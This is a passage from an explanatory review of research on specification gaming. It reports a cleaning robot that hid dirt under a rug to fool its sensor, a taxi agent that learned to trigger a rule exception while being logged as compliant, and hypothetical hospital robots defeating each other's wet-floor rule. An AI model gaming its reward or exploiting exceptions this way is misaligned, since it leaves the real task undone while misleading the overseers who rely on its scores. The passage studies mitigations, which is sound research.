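A cost can remove a loophole that the designer knows about. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a robot using a sensor that could not tell a clean floor from dirt under a rug. The robot covered two patches of dirt and disposed of none. Osei then added a cost for covering dirt or for picking it up without taking it to the bin, along with demonstrations of proper cleaning. The new robot covered nothing and disposed of two patches out of four. Osei proved that, in this environment, the cost equals the gap between the sensor's score and the real cleaning. The proof requires knowing every way to game the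 sensor, which is feasible on a 5-by-5 grid with six actions.

### What grid worlds leave out

Taxi-B is strong evidence for the narrow claim that an agent can learn to exploit an exception when its reward is ordinary and it is correctly recorded as committing no violations. The grid is small enough for a researcher to see when the taxi waits, what it gains and which exception it uses. In a large building, a researcher could mistake the same delay for caution or an effect of traffic.

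But a grid world cannot show how often real robots would do this, because the designer decides which exceptions exist and what they are worth. Osei trained and tested the robot on only one layout and makes no claim about others. Alcaraz's remedies need correct labels for compliance and defeat, and the longer rankings also need a list of the agent's goals. The six test problems have no chance events, and Alcaraz acknowledges that the correct path may differ when outcomes are uncertain.

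They also involve only one agent. Alcaraz warns that several agents could defeat each other's norms, a case the current definition of responsibility does not cover. For example, two hospital robots could block each other until both deliveries were late enough to count as urgent. Each robot would then have lifted the wet-floor rule for the other, but not for itself.
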